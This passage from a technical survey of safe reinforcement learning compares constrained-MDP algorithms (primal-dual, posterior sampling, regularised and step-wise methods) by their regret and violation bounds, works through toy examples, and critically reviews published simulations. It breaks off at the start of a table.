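OptPess-LP and DOPE can guarantee zero violation because they have a safe policy to run while their cost estimates are poor. A designer may lack such a policy and know only that some policy has an expected cost of $C_b$, below the budget. Early episodes may then be unsafe, because the agent doesn't yet know which policies meet the budget. It can still keep its total violation below a limit that does not grow with the number of episodes. Most methods for this replace the hard budget constraint in planning with a penalty on cost, weighted by a multiplier.

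### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^{\pi}+\lambda\,\big(C-V_c^{\pi}\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount subtracted from the objective for each unit of expected cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda C$ is constant, and the rest of the objective is the expected total of $r-\lambda c$. Maximising that total is an ordinary decision problem without a budget, which backward induction solves. For the grid of 625 cells, backward induction needs about as many multiplications as DOPE's extended linear program has unknowns, and it doesn't need a solver.

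Every price gives an upper bound on the best safe reward. The best safe policy costs at most $C$, so the second term is never negative for it, and the maximum of $L$ over all policies is at least $V_r^{\pi^*}$. For the robot that goes fast with probability $x$,

$$L=0.2+0.8x+\lambda(0.2-0.4x).$$

The maximum over $x$ is 1 when the multiplier is 0, 0.8 when it is 1, 0.6 when it is 2 and 0.8 when it is 3. The lowest of these maxima, 0.6, equals the best safe reward. This equality holds in every CMDP because the constrained problem is a linear program. The multiplier that gives the lowest maximum, 2, is also the rate at which the best reward rises with the robot's budget, so raising the budget by 0.01 raises the best reward by 0.02.

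At the best price $\lambda^*$, no policy has a Lagrangian above $V_r^{\pi^*}$. Applying this to a policy $\pi_b$ with slack $D$ gives $V_r^{\pi_b}+\lambda^*D\le V_r^{\pi^*}$, so

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_b}}{D}\le\frac HD.$$

The same ratio determined the size of DOPE's reward bonus.

### OptPess-PrimalDual

The best multiplier is unknown in advance, so the agent adjusts its multiplier as it learns. OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, requires the value of $C_b$ but not the policy that achieves it. The multiplier starts at $\lambda_1=0$. In episode $k$, the agent does the following:

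1. It computes its estimates and shifts both reward and cost in the favourable direction:
$$\tilde r=\hat r+(1+HS)\beta,\qquad \tilde c=\hat c-(1+HS)\beta.$$
2. It sets a safety margin $\varepsilon_k$, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$, and a scale $\eta_k=DH\sqrt k$.
3. It finds the policy $\pi_k$ by backward induction in the estimated model, with reward $\tilde r-(\lambda_k/\eta_k)\,\tilde c$.
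4. It computes that policy's estimated cost $\hat V_k$, replacing a negative value by zero, and updates the multiplier:
$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\hat V_k+\varepsilon_k-C\}.$$
5. It runs $\pi_k$ for $H$ steps and adds the observations to its counts.

In this algorithm, $\lambda_k$ is a running total of excess cost, and the multiplier on cost is $\lambda_k/\eta_k$. Apart from a constant term, the total can grow like $8H^2\sqrt k$, and dividing by $\eta_k$ keeps the multiplier near or below $8H/D$.

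OptPess-PrimalDual underestimates cost and gets all its pessimism from a safety margin $\varepsilon_k$, which tightens the budget from $C$ to $C-\varepsilon_k$. In early episodes the margin may be so large that no policy meets the tightened budget. A linear program would then have no solution, but the Lagrangian still has a maximiser, so the agent always has a policy to run.

### How the margins cancel the error

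The update rule gives $\lambda_{k+1}\ge\lambda_k+\hat V_k+\varepsilon_k-C$. Adding this up over $K$ episodes bounds the estimated excess cost by $\lambda_{K+1}-\sum_k\varepsilon_k$. The true excess also includes the estimation errors:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-C\big)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\hat V_k\big)+\lambda_{K+1}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_k.$$

The first two terms on the right grow with $\sqrt K$, and Liu and colleagues choose the margins so that their sum grows at least as fast. The margin is

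$$\varepsilon_k=5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{\ell_k+1}{\sqrt{k\,\ell_k}},\qquad \ell_k=\ln\frac{16S^2AHk}{\delta}.$$

This is the rate at which $10H^2\sqrt{S^3A\,k\,\ell_k}$ increases with $k$, so the margins add up to about that amount. The estimation errors add up to at most $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\,\ell_K}$, plus terms that grow only logarithmically. After a million episodes of the three-state problem with six steps and $\delta=0.05$, the leading terms, in units of $H^2\sqrt K$, are 290 for the errors, 8 for the multiplier and 362 for the margins. The margins exceed the sum of the other two, so the growing part of the bound disappears.

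The remaining violation comes from the early episodes. Until the margin falls to half the slack, the tightened budget may be impossible to meet, so the multiplier can keep rising and the bound on it does not apply. The margin takes on the order of $H^4S^3A/D^2$ episodes to fall that far. This number does not depend on $K$, so the cumulative violation stays bounded however long the agent learns.

A bounded violation can still be large. In the three-state problem, with a budget of 3 and a slack of 2.4, the printed margin exceeds the budget for the first 5.4 million episodes and reaches half the slack after about 36 million. An episode can exceed the budget by at most 3, and the violation bound allows for that excess in each of those 36 million episodes, so the bound is vacuous over that period.

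The margin also lowers the reward by at most $H\varepsilon_k/D$ per episode, for the same reason that the safety margin does under strict feasibility. Summing this reduction over the episodes gives a regret of order $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/D$, the same as for OptPess-LP.

### Safe PSRL: sampling a model

*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) keeps the margins and the multiplier but removes the bonuses. Its algorithm, Safe PSRL, starts with a prior distribution over transition models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each episode, it draws one model from the current distribution and plans as though that model were true.

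With a uniform prior and 34 cases of damage in 100 fast trips, the robot's draws for the damage probability would mostly fall between 0.25 and 0.44. Some draws understate the risk of going fast and others overstate it. This variation leads the robot to try actions it has little data on, and the variation shrinks as data accumulate.

The proof uses the fact that, given the data, the sampled model and the true model have the same distribution. The best reward achievable in one therefore equals, on average, the best reward achievable in the other. An agent that adds bonuses has to make its planned reward an overestimate to get a comparable inequality.

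Safe PSRL has regret of order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/D$ and bounded cumulative violation. Its margin is smaller than OptPess-PrimalDual's because it grows with $H^{1.5}S$ instead of $H^2S^{1.5}$. In the three-state problem, the margin that the proof uses falls to half the slack after about 1.3 million episodes. The paper's formula gives 54,000, but it leaves out a logarithm. Part of the improvement comes from an easier problem, in which the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the agent can therefore pool its data across steps.

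The guarantee is also weaker in that Kalagarla and colleagues bound only the expected violation, averaged over the prior and over all possible runs. Low costs can therefore offset high ones, both across environments and across episodes. The prior must also contain only models in which some policy has a cost of at most $C_b$, and the designer must know $C_b$.

### Fast episodes offset by slow ones

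The robot example shows how a bound on cumulative violation can be misleading. Suppose the robot plans with its plain estimate of the damage probability, 0.34, and a fixed margin of 0.05. It always goes fast when the multiplier is below $0.8/0.34 \approx 2.35$ and always goes slow when the multiplier is above that.

The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot goes fast in the first episode. Its estimated cost is 0.34, and the multiplier rises by

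$$0.34+0.05-0.2=0.19.$$

With $\eta_k=0.4\sqrt k$, the penalty weight in the second episode is 0.34, far too low to change the policy. If the estimate and the margin stay the same, the robot goes fast in each of the first 26 episodes, until the penalty weight first exceeds 2.35. After that, the robot switches back and forth between policies.

| | Fast episode | Slow episode |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the multiplier | +0.19 | −0.15 |
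| True expected cost | 0.4 | 0 |
| True excess over the budget | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In the long run the rises and falls have to balance, which happens when about 44 per cent of episodes are fast. The average expected cost is then 0.176, which is within the budget. Without the margin, 59 per cent of episodes would be fast and the average expected cost would be 0.235, so the margin does offset the underestimate.

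Yet every fast episode has an expected cost of 0.4, twice the budget. The strong violation grows by about 88 per thousand episodes, and more data does not stop it. Even with the exact damage probability and no margin, the robot would go fast in half of its episodes, as in the earlier alternating schedule. A designer who stopped the learning and kept the current policy would get a robot that always goes slow or always goes fast.

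### A penalty on the excess alone

CPD-PO, the algorithm in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, sets the multiplier differently. The multiplier is zero if the lower estimate of the current policy's cost is within the budget, and $(H+1)/\zeta$ otherwise, where $\zeta$ is the largest slack of any policy.

An ordinary multiplier pays the agent for staying under budget. At a price of 2, all the robot's policies tie, so alternation costs nothing. CPD-PO removes the payment. For the robot the high value is $3/0.2=15$, and with accurate estimates the objective becomes

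$$0.2+0.8x-15\max\{0,\;0.4x-0.2\}.$$

Tossing a coin scores 0.6, always going slow scores 0.2 and always going fast scores −2. Alternating between always slow and always fast averages −0.9. The penalty is large enough in any CMDP because the optimal multiplier is at most $H/\zeta$, so with a larger multiplier, the penalty for violating the constraint outweighs any reward gained by doing so.

The jumps in the multiplier change the agent's objective abruptly between episodes. CPD-PO therefore passes the penalised rewards to a policy optimisation method designed for objectives that change arbitrarily. This method adjusts the action probabilities state by state, without a linear program. Strong regret and strong violation are both of order $\sqrt K$, the rate that Efroni and colleagues had reached with linear programs. The algorithm needs $\zeta$ as an input.

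### Regularisation, and margins that cover each episode

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, go further and keep the strong violation constant up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines shrinking margins with two regularisation terms, both weighted by a small number $\tau$:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^{\pi}+\lambda\,\big(C-\varepsilon-V_c^{\pi}\big)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

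The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are. The agent chooses a policy to maximise $L_\tau$ and a multiplier to minimise it.

The entropy term replaces the robot's sudden switch with a gradual one. With $\tau=0.01$, the robot goes fast with probability 0.60 when the multiplier is 1.99, 0.50 when it is 2 and 0.40 when it is 2.01. Without the term, the probability would drop from 1 to 0 at a multiplier of 2. The squared term penalizes large multipliers, so each update shrinks the old multiplier slightly, which damps the swings. With both terms, the problem has a single solution towards which the policy and the multiplier can settle.

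That solution is slightly unsafe without a margin. At the minimum over $\lambda$, the expected cost equals $C-\varepsilon+\tau\lambda$, so the squared term adds $\tau\lambda$ to the cost. For the robot this is $0.01\times2=0.02$, giving an expected cost of 0.22. Setting the margin $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 restores the coin toss exactly.

FlexDOME does not solve this problem afresh before each episode. It evaluates the current policy by a backward pass with optimistic estimates, shifts probability towards actions with higher values, and moves the multiplier a small step. Let $\Phi_k$ measure the distance of the current policy and multiplier from the regularised solution. Zuo and colleagues prove that, once the margin is at most half the slack,

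$$V_c^{\pi_k}-C\;\le\;H^{1.5}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}+\frac{4H}{\zeta}\tau_k-\varepsilon_k.$$

OptPess-PrimalDual needs only the sum of its margins to exceed the sum of its errors. FlexDOME bounds strong violation, so its margin must cover the error in each episode separately. The error from the starting policy shrinks like $k^{-1/2}$ and the error from taking finite steps like $k^{-1/3}$. The statistical error and the regularisation weight shrink only like $k^{-1/6}$, so the margin must shrink at that rate too, apart from a logarithmic factor.

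The reward lost in episode $k$ is proportional to the margin, which shrinks like $k^{-1/6}$, so the total loss over $K$ episodes grows like $K^{5/6}$. Halving the average loss therefore takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when regret is of order $\sqrt K$.

The table, which follows Zuo and colleagues, compares growth rates for methods that bound strong violation without knowing a safe policy. UOpt-RPGPD is a 2024 algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues. The fourth column gives only the power of $K$ in the regret bound and omits the factors for states, actions and steps.

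| Algorithm | Strong regret | Strong violation | Regret term for a million episodes | Does the last policy converge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD-PO | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | Not guaranteed |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | 380,000 | Yes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | $K^{6/7}$ | $K^{6/7}$ | 139,000 | Yes |
| FlexDOME | $K^{5/6}$ | constant, up to logarithms | 100,000 | Yes |

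Convergence of the last policy matters if a designer wants to stop learning and keep the agent's current policy. If the margin and regularisation weight are proportional to a target $u$, and the step size is proportional to $u^3$, then after about $u^{-4}$ episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, FlexDOME reaches a policy with zero constraint violation and a reward within order $u$ of the best safe reward.

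As with OptPess-PrimalDual, the constant can be very large. The violation bound allows an excess of up to $H$ in every episode until the margin falls to half the slack. The number of such episodes grows at least like $H^9$, which is about 10 million when $H = 6$.

### When no policy has slack

The bounds for OptPess-PrimalDual, Safe PSRL and FlexDOME all break down as the largest slack approaches zero. In the earlier example where going slow damages the robot with probability 0.2, any margin would make the tightened problem infeasible.

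*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm whose regret and violation are both of order $\sqrt K$ when the costs come from fixed but unknown distributions, even if no policy is strictly safe. The violation is no longer constant, but an agent limited to policies it can prove safe would go slow forever in this case.

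### Finding a safe policy first

An agent can also confine its violations to an opening phase, while it looks for a baseline. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems with several rewards and budgets. With one reward and one budget, its algorithm CSTRL-US works as follows.

1. It ignores the reward and learns to lower the cost. After each episode it adds the budget minus the observed cost to a running total.
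2. It stops when the total exceeds a threshold of order $H^2S\sqrt{At}$ after $t$ episodes. The threshold is large enough to cover learning and sampling errors, so the policies run so far are, with high probability, strictly safe on average.
3. It takes a lottery over those policies as its baseline and computes a cautious estimate of the baseline's cost.
4. In each later episode it computes a new policy and tosses a biased coin between it and the baseline. As in MA-OPS, the probabilities keep the expected cost within the budget under every model consistent with the data.

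With several budgets, a second learner in the first phase shifts attention to whichever budget the agent is furthest from meeting.

A trained cost-minimising agent saves about $\zeta$ per episode, so the running total grows like $\zeta t$ and crosses the threshold after roughly $H^4S^2A/\zeta^2$ episodes. For the three-state problem, where $\zeta=3$, that is about 2,600 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The strong violation over the whole run is at most $H$ times the length of this phase, however many episodes follow, and every policy after the phase is safe with high probability. The stopping rule uses only observed costs, so the designer doesn't have to supply a value for the slack, which OptPess-PrimalDual, Safe PSRL, CPD-PO and FlexDOME require.

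With a single reward, the guarantee implies a regret of order $\sqrt K$, a much better rate than FlexDOME's $K^{5/6}$. But CSTRL-US must solve a convex program over occupancy measures before each episode, whereas FlexDOME needs only backward passes. The regret bound for CSTRL-US is also loose. Its leading term is of order $H^5S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}/\zeta^2$, which for the three-state problem after a million episodes is 6.3 million, more than the maximum possible regret of 6 million.

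After the first phase, "safe" is a weaker guarantee than it is for DOPE, because it holds only on average over the coin and the lottery. As with the strict method of Liu, Li and Yang, individual policies in the lottery may exceed the budget, and the agent runs whichever one it draws for a whole episode. Replacing the lottery with an equivalent ordinary policy would avoid this, but computing that policy exactly requires the true transition probabilities.

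## What the simulations show

Regret bounds describe the worst case and usually leave out constants, so they are a poor guide to how an algorithm performs on a particular problem. Simulations can measure this directly, because the experimenter knows the true model and can compute the exact expected cost of every policy the agent runs. The main tests of OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ use very small problems, with 3 to 21 states.

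### The DOPE test problems

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP and OptPess-LP on three problems, averaging results over 20 random seeds. They also ran AlwaysSafe on the first problem.

The first problem is the circle of three states with six steps and a budget of 3. Moving on earns nothing, and staying earns 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state, or 1/3, 2/3 or 1 after rescaling to the usual range. The best safe policy goes to the third state and stays there for three steps, which earns 3 after rescaling. (The paper's appendix calls these numbers an objective cost. If the agent minimised them, it would simply always move on, and the budget would be irrelevant.)

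The second problem is the media player. Fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 at each step and slow service with probability 0.1, while playback removes packets at random. The agent tries to avoid an empty buffer, which can stall the video. Each use of fast service costs 1, and the budget for the 10 steps is 5.

In the third problem, a shop manages its stock of one product for a week. It can store six items and decides each day how many to buy. A purchase costs 4 plus 2 per item, and storing an item costs 1 per day. Each sale brings in 8, although the printed formula gives no revenue on days when the shop sells out. After rescaling, the weekly budget is 3.5. The description lists only five probabilities, which sum to 0.8, for seven possible levels of demand.

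The baselines come from solving each problem with the true model and a stricter budget. The paper is inconsistent about whether the stricter budget is a fifth or a tenth of the real one. The calculations below use a fifth.

### Regret and violations

OptPess-LP performed very poorly on all three problems because of the constants in its confidence intervals, which Bura and colleagues used exactly as published. The table shows how many times OptPess-LP and DOPE must visit each state-action pair on the baseline's path before they can leave the baseline, for a million episodes and $\delta=0.05$. The figures for DOPE on the two larger problems count only the second term of each Bernstein radius, so the actual requirements are higher.

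| Problem | States | OptPess-LP | DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 219,000 | 7,300 |
| Shop | 7 | 1.7 million | more than 13,000 |
| Media player | 21 | 32 million | more than 57,000 |

OptPess-LP would therefore run the baseline for all million episodes in the two larger problems. In the circle, the baseline earns 0.6 per episode, a loss of 2.4. Over the start-up phase, this adds up to a loss of at least 526,000 for OptPess-LP, compared with about 17,500 for DOPE. The poor results are evidence against OptPess-LP's published formula, and a version with smaller constants might do much better.

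In the shop problem, DOPE's regret grew linearly with the number of episodes at first, then slowed to the $\sqrt K$ rate. Bura and colleagues report that this change came when the agent stopped running the baseline, as the theory predicts. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint.

OptCMDP had lower regret than DOPE in the shop problem, but its total constraint violation kept growing, though more slowly than the number of episodes. Bura and colleagues attribute the difference in regret to DOPE's pessimistic constraint. Some of OptCMDP's advantage may also come from its violations, since an episode over budget can have negative regret.

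AlwaysSafe's regret on the circle grew linearly, so its policies did not approach the best safe one. The original AlwaysSafe experiments compared the policies' expected performance with the optimum. Bura and colleagues object that a policy can look close to optimal by this measure while its regret grows linearly. For example, a policy that falls short by 0.05 per episode accumulates a regret of 50,000 over a million episodes.

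### How much the baseline matters

Bura and colleagues also ran DOPE with different baselines. A good baseline reduced regret, but not by very much. The theory suggests a stronger effect, because the formula for DOPE's start-up length divides by the square of the slack.

The effect is probably weaker partly because each baseline in these tests is the best policy for its own cost. In the circle, such a baseline stays only in the third state and its reward equals its cost, so its loss per episode equals the slack. When the slack falls to a quarter of its size, the start-up may take 16 times as long, but each episode loses only a quarter as much, so the total start-up loss rises fourfold.

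A designer's existing policy may be much worse than the baselines tested. A baseline that stays only in the first state collects a third of the reward for the same cost. At a cost of 2.4, its reward is 0.8 per episode, which is 2.2 below the optimum instead of 0.6. The simulations test DOPE only with well-chosen baselines of different costs, and a poor baseline that uses most of the budget could affect its performance far more.

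### DOPE+ against DOPE

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified circle, running each algorithm five times for 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, with a cost budget of 18. The agent starts in a random state and has two actions. One has zero reward and cost and usually leaves the agent where it is. The other has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the state, and moves the agent on with probability 0.8. The agent sees only noisy rewards and costs. The baseline is a randomly drawn policy with an expected cost below 15, so the slack is at least 3.

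DOPE and DOPE+ both ran the baseline policy until their extended linear program had a solution. After that, DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. The linear program has only 540 variables, and the whole experiment ran on an Apple M2 Pro.

The plots start only when each algorithm's program first has a solution, so they leave out the regret from the start-up phase. This regret could be a large part of the total, since a randomly drawn policy is unlikely to earn much reward. The theory also predicts the greatest difference between the two algorithms in this phase. With a slack of 3, the start-up formulas give, before constants and logarithms, 54,000 episodes for DOPE+ and 1.62 million for DOPE, which is eight times the length of the experiment.

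### The stated constants and the experiment

A more serious problem is that, with the constants in the preprint, DOPE+'s linear program would never have a solution, so there would be no regret to plot. The largest term in its correction is $10^4H^2S^2$ times the square of a logarithm, divided by the number of visits. With $H=30$, $S=3$ and a squared logarithm of about 484, this term is about 196,000 per step even after 200,000 visits, the most any pair can have at a given step. Every policy's pessimistic cost over the 30 steps is therefore at least about 5.9 million, while the budget is 18.

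Removing this term, which is part of the constant $\eta$ in the correction, doesn't solve the problem. The table gives the smallest possible corrections at the end of the run, assuming the agent has visited every pair 200,000 times at every step.

| Correction | Per step | Over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DOPE+, as stated in the preprint | 196,000 | 5.9 million |
| DOPE+, without the $\eta$ term | 2.25 | 67 |
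| DOPE, as repaired by Yu and colleagues | 2.27 | 68 |
| DOPE, with summed radii and coefficient $2H$ | 1.78 | 53 |

All four totals exceed the budget of 18. With the smaller coefficient $H$ and the radii that Bura and colleagues printed, DOPE's total would be 17 if the agent visited every pair in every episode, which is impossible. If it divides its visits evenly among the three states and always takes the same action, the total rises to 31. The plotted curves must therefore come from versions with smaller corrections. Yu and colleagues do not mention any rescaling in describing the experiment.

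The size of the rescaling affects the comparison. To fit DOPE+'s full correction within the budget, the experimenters would have to divide it by more than 300,000, and dividing DOPE's correction by the same factor would reduce it to almost nothing. If they instead dropped the $\eta$ term, the remaining corrections would be almost equal after 200,000 visits, but after 20,000 visits DOPE+'s would be larger, at 9.7 per step compared with 7.8 for the repaired DOPE. DOPE+ has a consistent advantage only in the leading term, where its coefficient is $8\sqrt{30}=43.8$ instead of $2\times30=60$, or 27 per cent lower.

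These calculations use the 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Yu and colleagues describe their error bound as a function of the estimated transition model, which the algorithm can choose to its advantage. The published correction may therefore differ from the preprint's.

The experiment supports the claim that a version of DOPE+ with smaller corrections had lower regret than some version of DOPE on this problem, once both had left the baseline. It doesn't confirm the $\sqrt H$ improvement in the regret bound, which would require runs with several values of $H$. The preprint's safety theorem doesn't cover an algorithm with smaller corrections, but the absence of violations suggests that the stated corrections are much larger than this problem requires.

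### How strongly clean runs support the safety guarantee

The zero-violation guarantee covers a whole learning run, so each run counts as one observation, however many episodes it contains. If 20 runs contain no unsafe policy, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of runs would fail. Five such runs rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent.

For DOPE+, the theorem guarantees safety with probability at least $1-14\delta$, which is 86 per cent at the experiment's $\delta=0.01$. If the true failure rate were the maximum 14 per cent, five runs would all be safe 47 per cent of the time. Showing that fewer than 1 per cent of runs fail would take about 300 runs, all of them safe.

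The test problems are also relatively easy to keep safe. In both versions of the circle and in the media player, the cost depends only on the action, so errors in the transition probabilities affect the expected cost only if the policy acts differently in different states. In the shop, the cost also depends on the stock, but one extra item adds little to it. None includes a rare transition into a state with a high, lasting cost, such as an early machine breakdown. An unsafe policy would be harder to detect in a problem with such a transition, because the agent might see the transition only a few times.

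The simulations also satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction. The states contain everything that matters for the next transition, the transition probabilities stay the same from one episode to the next, and the baseline is safe. Bura and colleagues used the true model to compute their baselines, which a designer cannot do in an unknown environment. If a designer believed that a baseline for the circle cost 0.6 when it cost 3.2, every start-up episode would be unsafe. Neither set of experiments tests what happens after such a mistake.

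## Per-step limits, changing rewards, large state spaces and fixed data

OptPess-LP and DOPE assume that the budget limits the expected cost of a whole episode, the rewards follow fixed distributions, the agent can count its visits to every state, and it can keep collecting data. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions. Dropping each one makes a different part of the method fail, but the rest can often be kept.

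### Limits on every step

A per-step limit $\tau$ requires $c_h(s,a)\le\tau$ for every action the agent takes, where $c_h(s,a)$ is the action's expected cost, so a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one. A policy that meets the limit $\tau=C/H$ at every step also meets the budget $C$, but a policy that meets the budget often exceeds the limit at some step. In the three-state circle, staying costs 1 and the budget for six steps is 3. A per-step limit of 0.5 rules out staying, so the best reward falls from 3 to zero. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which may use a lot of energy for a short time as long as its battery does not run out.

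Planning is easier under a per-step limit because the branches of an episode no longer share a budget. Once the agent knows which actions are safe, it can work backwards from the last step and choose one action per state, without a linear program or randomisation. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, define an action as safe if its expected cost is at most $\tau$ and every state it can lead to has a safe action at the next step.

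If the robot that chooses between slow and fast has a cost limit of 0.2 at each step, no action is safe in the damaged state, where the cost is always 1. Going fast is therefore unsafe, however small the probability of damage.

Pessimism no longer works as a way to explore under a per-step limit. With an episode budget, the agent can try an unknown action with a small probability and keep the expected cost low, but a per-step limit applies however rarely the agent takes the action. An agent restricted to provably safe actions therefore needs more prior knowledge than a baseline policy. The 2023 algorithm for instantaneous hard constraints assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible and has an initial set of safe states and actions. Wachi and Sui (2020) model safety as a Gaussian process, which implies that similar states have similar safety values. The agent can then use measurements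 in one state to estimate the safety of its neighbours and gradually extend the region it considers safe.

### Allowing violations and bounding their sum

Without such knowledge, the agent can treat every action as safe until the data show otherwise. Some of its actions will then break the limit, so the guarantee bounds the total excess, and a step below the limit does not offset one above it. SUCBVI, the algorithm in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), takes this approach for costs that depend only on the state.

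With high probability, SUCBVI's set of candidate actions contains all the safe ones, so the best safe policy is never excluded and the agent does not need a bonus to make up for pessimism. The regret is of order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, with no slack in the denominator, which matches the order of the lower bound for learning without a cost limit.

The total violation is of order $\sqrt{SHK}$. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least $\Delta$, it is only of order

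$$\frac S\Delta+S^2AH^2,$$

which does not grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithms. The second term allows for surprises, in which an action that looked safe leads for the first time to a state with no safe continuation. There are at most $S^2AH$ possible transitions, and each surprise can add at most $H$ to the violation.

SVAE, a 2026 algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, extends this approach to costs that also depend on the action. A safe policy must exist, but the agent doesn't need to know one. Before each episode, SVAE does the following:

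1. It computes a lower confidence bound on the cost of every action.
2. Working backwards, it keeps the actions whose lower bound is at most $\tau$ and whose observed next states all have a candidate action of their own.
3. In the same backward pass, it chooses the candidate action with the highest optimistic value in each state. The exploration bonus is smaller where the observed rewards and the estimated future values vary less.

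If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least $\Delta$, the violation is of order $SAH/\Delta+S^2AH^2$. Otherwise it is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2$. For the circle with a limit of 0.5, $\Delta$ is 0.5. After a million episodes, the first formula gives 720 and the second about 15,300, ignoring constants and logarithms.

SVAE's regret bound depends on how hard the particular problem is:

$$\sqrt{SAHK\,\mathrm{Var}^*}+S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{K,I\}}+S^2AH^2.$$

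$\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any safe policy. A cost limit can reduce it by ruling out actions with random outcomes. Suppose a safe path contains at most three random transitions, and the possible outcomes of each differ by at most 2 in expected future reward. Then the transitions contribute at most $\tfrac14\times2^2\times3=3$ to the variance. If $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is zero, the regret bound grows only logarithmically with $K$.

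The quantity $I$ measures how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions. An action that exceeds the limit by $g$ contributes $1/g^2$. An action that is unsafe because it may lead to an unsafe state contributes the difficulty of recognising that state, divided by the probability of reaching it. For the robot, the damaged state exceeds the limit by 0.8, so going fast contributes $(1/0.8^2)/0.4=3.9$. If the probability of damage were only 0.001, the contribution would be about 1,560, because the robot would rarely reach the damaged state.

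Zuo and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAHK\,\mathrm{Var}^*}+\sqrt{SAH\min\{K,I\}}$ for a certain range of problem sizes, which confirms that both sources of difficulty are real. The identification term in SVAE's bound is larger than the one in the lower bound by a factor of $H\sqrt S$, so it may be improvable.

### Rewards that change between episodes

Suppose the transition probabilities and cost distributions stay fixed, but an adversary chooses a new reward table before every episode. The agent observes rewards only for the state-action pairs it visits. Regret is now the gap between what the agent earns and what the best single safe policy would have earned over all episodes.

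The confidence set and the pessimistic cost remain valid because they concern only transitions and costs. The optimistic reward estimate is no longer valid, since past averages may not predict the next rewards. Planning for the best past average can therefore fail completely. For example, the courier robot has enough budget to go fast on one of its two roads. Suppose it always picks the road with the higher total reward so far, and the adversary puts a reward of 1 on the other road each time. The robot earns nothing, whereas committing to either road would have earned about 0.25 per episode.

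S-OPS, from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by changing its plan gradually. It works with losses, defined as 1 minus the reward. After each episode, it does the following.

1. It estimates the loss table by dividing each observed loss by an upper bound on the probability of visiting that pair, plus a small constant. Pairs that it did not visit get an estimate of zero.
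2. It multiplies each entry of its planned occupancy measure by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell}$, where $\hat\ell$ is the estimated loss and $\eta$ a small step size.
3. It replaces the result by the closest occupancy measure that fits the confidence set and meets the budget under optimistic costs. This gives a candidate policy, which may be unsafe.
4. It computes an upper bound $w$ on the candidate's true expected cost.
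5. If $w$ exceeds $C$, it runs the baseline in the next episode with probability
$$\lambda=\frac{w-C}{w-C_b}$$
and the candidate otherwise.

The division in the first step corrects for pairs that the agent rarely visits. If a pair has a loss of 0.5 and the agent visits it in one episode out of ten, the estimate is about 5 in that episode and 0 in the others, so it averages 0.5.

The last step makes the episode safe because the expected cost is at most $\lambda C_b+(1-\lambda)w=C$. After 100 fast trips, an optimistic candidate for the first robot would go fast with probability 0.979. Its pessimistic cost is $0.979\times0.476=0.466$, so S-OPS runs it with probability $0.2/0.466=0.43$. Overall, the robot goes fast with probability 0.42, the same as when it planned directly with the upper end of the interval. But if the coin selects the candidate, the true expected cost of that episode is 0.392,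 which is above the limit of 0.2.

### Better rates for the same algorithm

The first regret bound for S-OPS was of order $H^4S\sqrt{AK}/\min\{D,D^2\}$. Zuo and Stradi reduce the leading term to $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/D$ by improving the proof. They also require the agent to know only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, whereas the original analysis required the exact value.

The improvement comes from the formula for $\lambda$. For a single budget, rearranging it gives

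$$\lambda D=(1-\lambda)(w-C).$$

Running the baseline loses at most $H$ in reward, so the expected loss from the coin toss is at most $H\lambda=\frac HD(1-\lambda)(w-C)$. The excess $w-C$ reflects estimation errors, which the agent corrects when it runs the candidate. It does so with probability $1-\lambda$, so the same probability weights both the error and the new data. The earlier proof bounded the unweighted errors instead and used only the fact that $1-\lambda$ is at least $D/H$, which added another factor of $H/D$ to its bound when the slack is below 1.

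MA-OPS also relies on this proof, because it runs S-OPS once it has found a safer baseline. The table gives the leading terms of the two S-OPS bounds for the three-state problem after a million episodes.

| | Slack 2.4 | Slack 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
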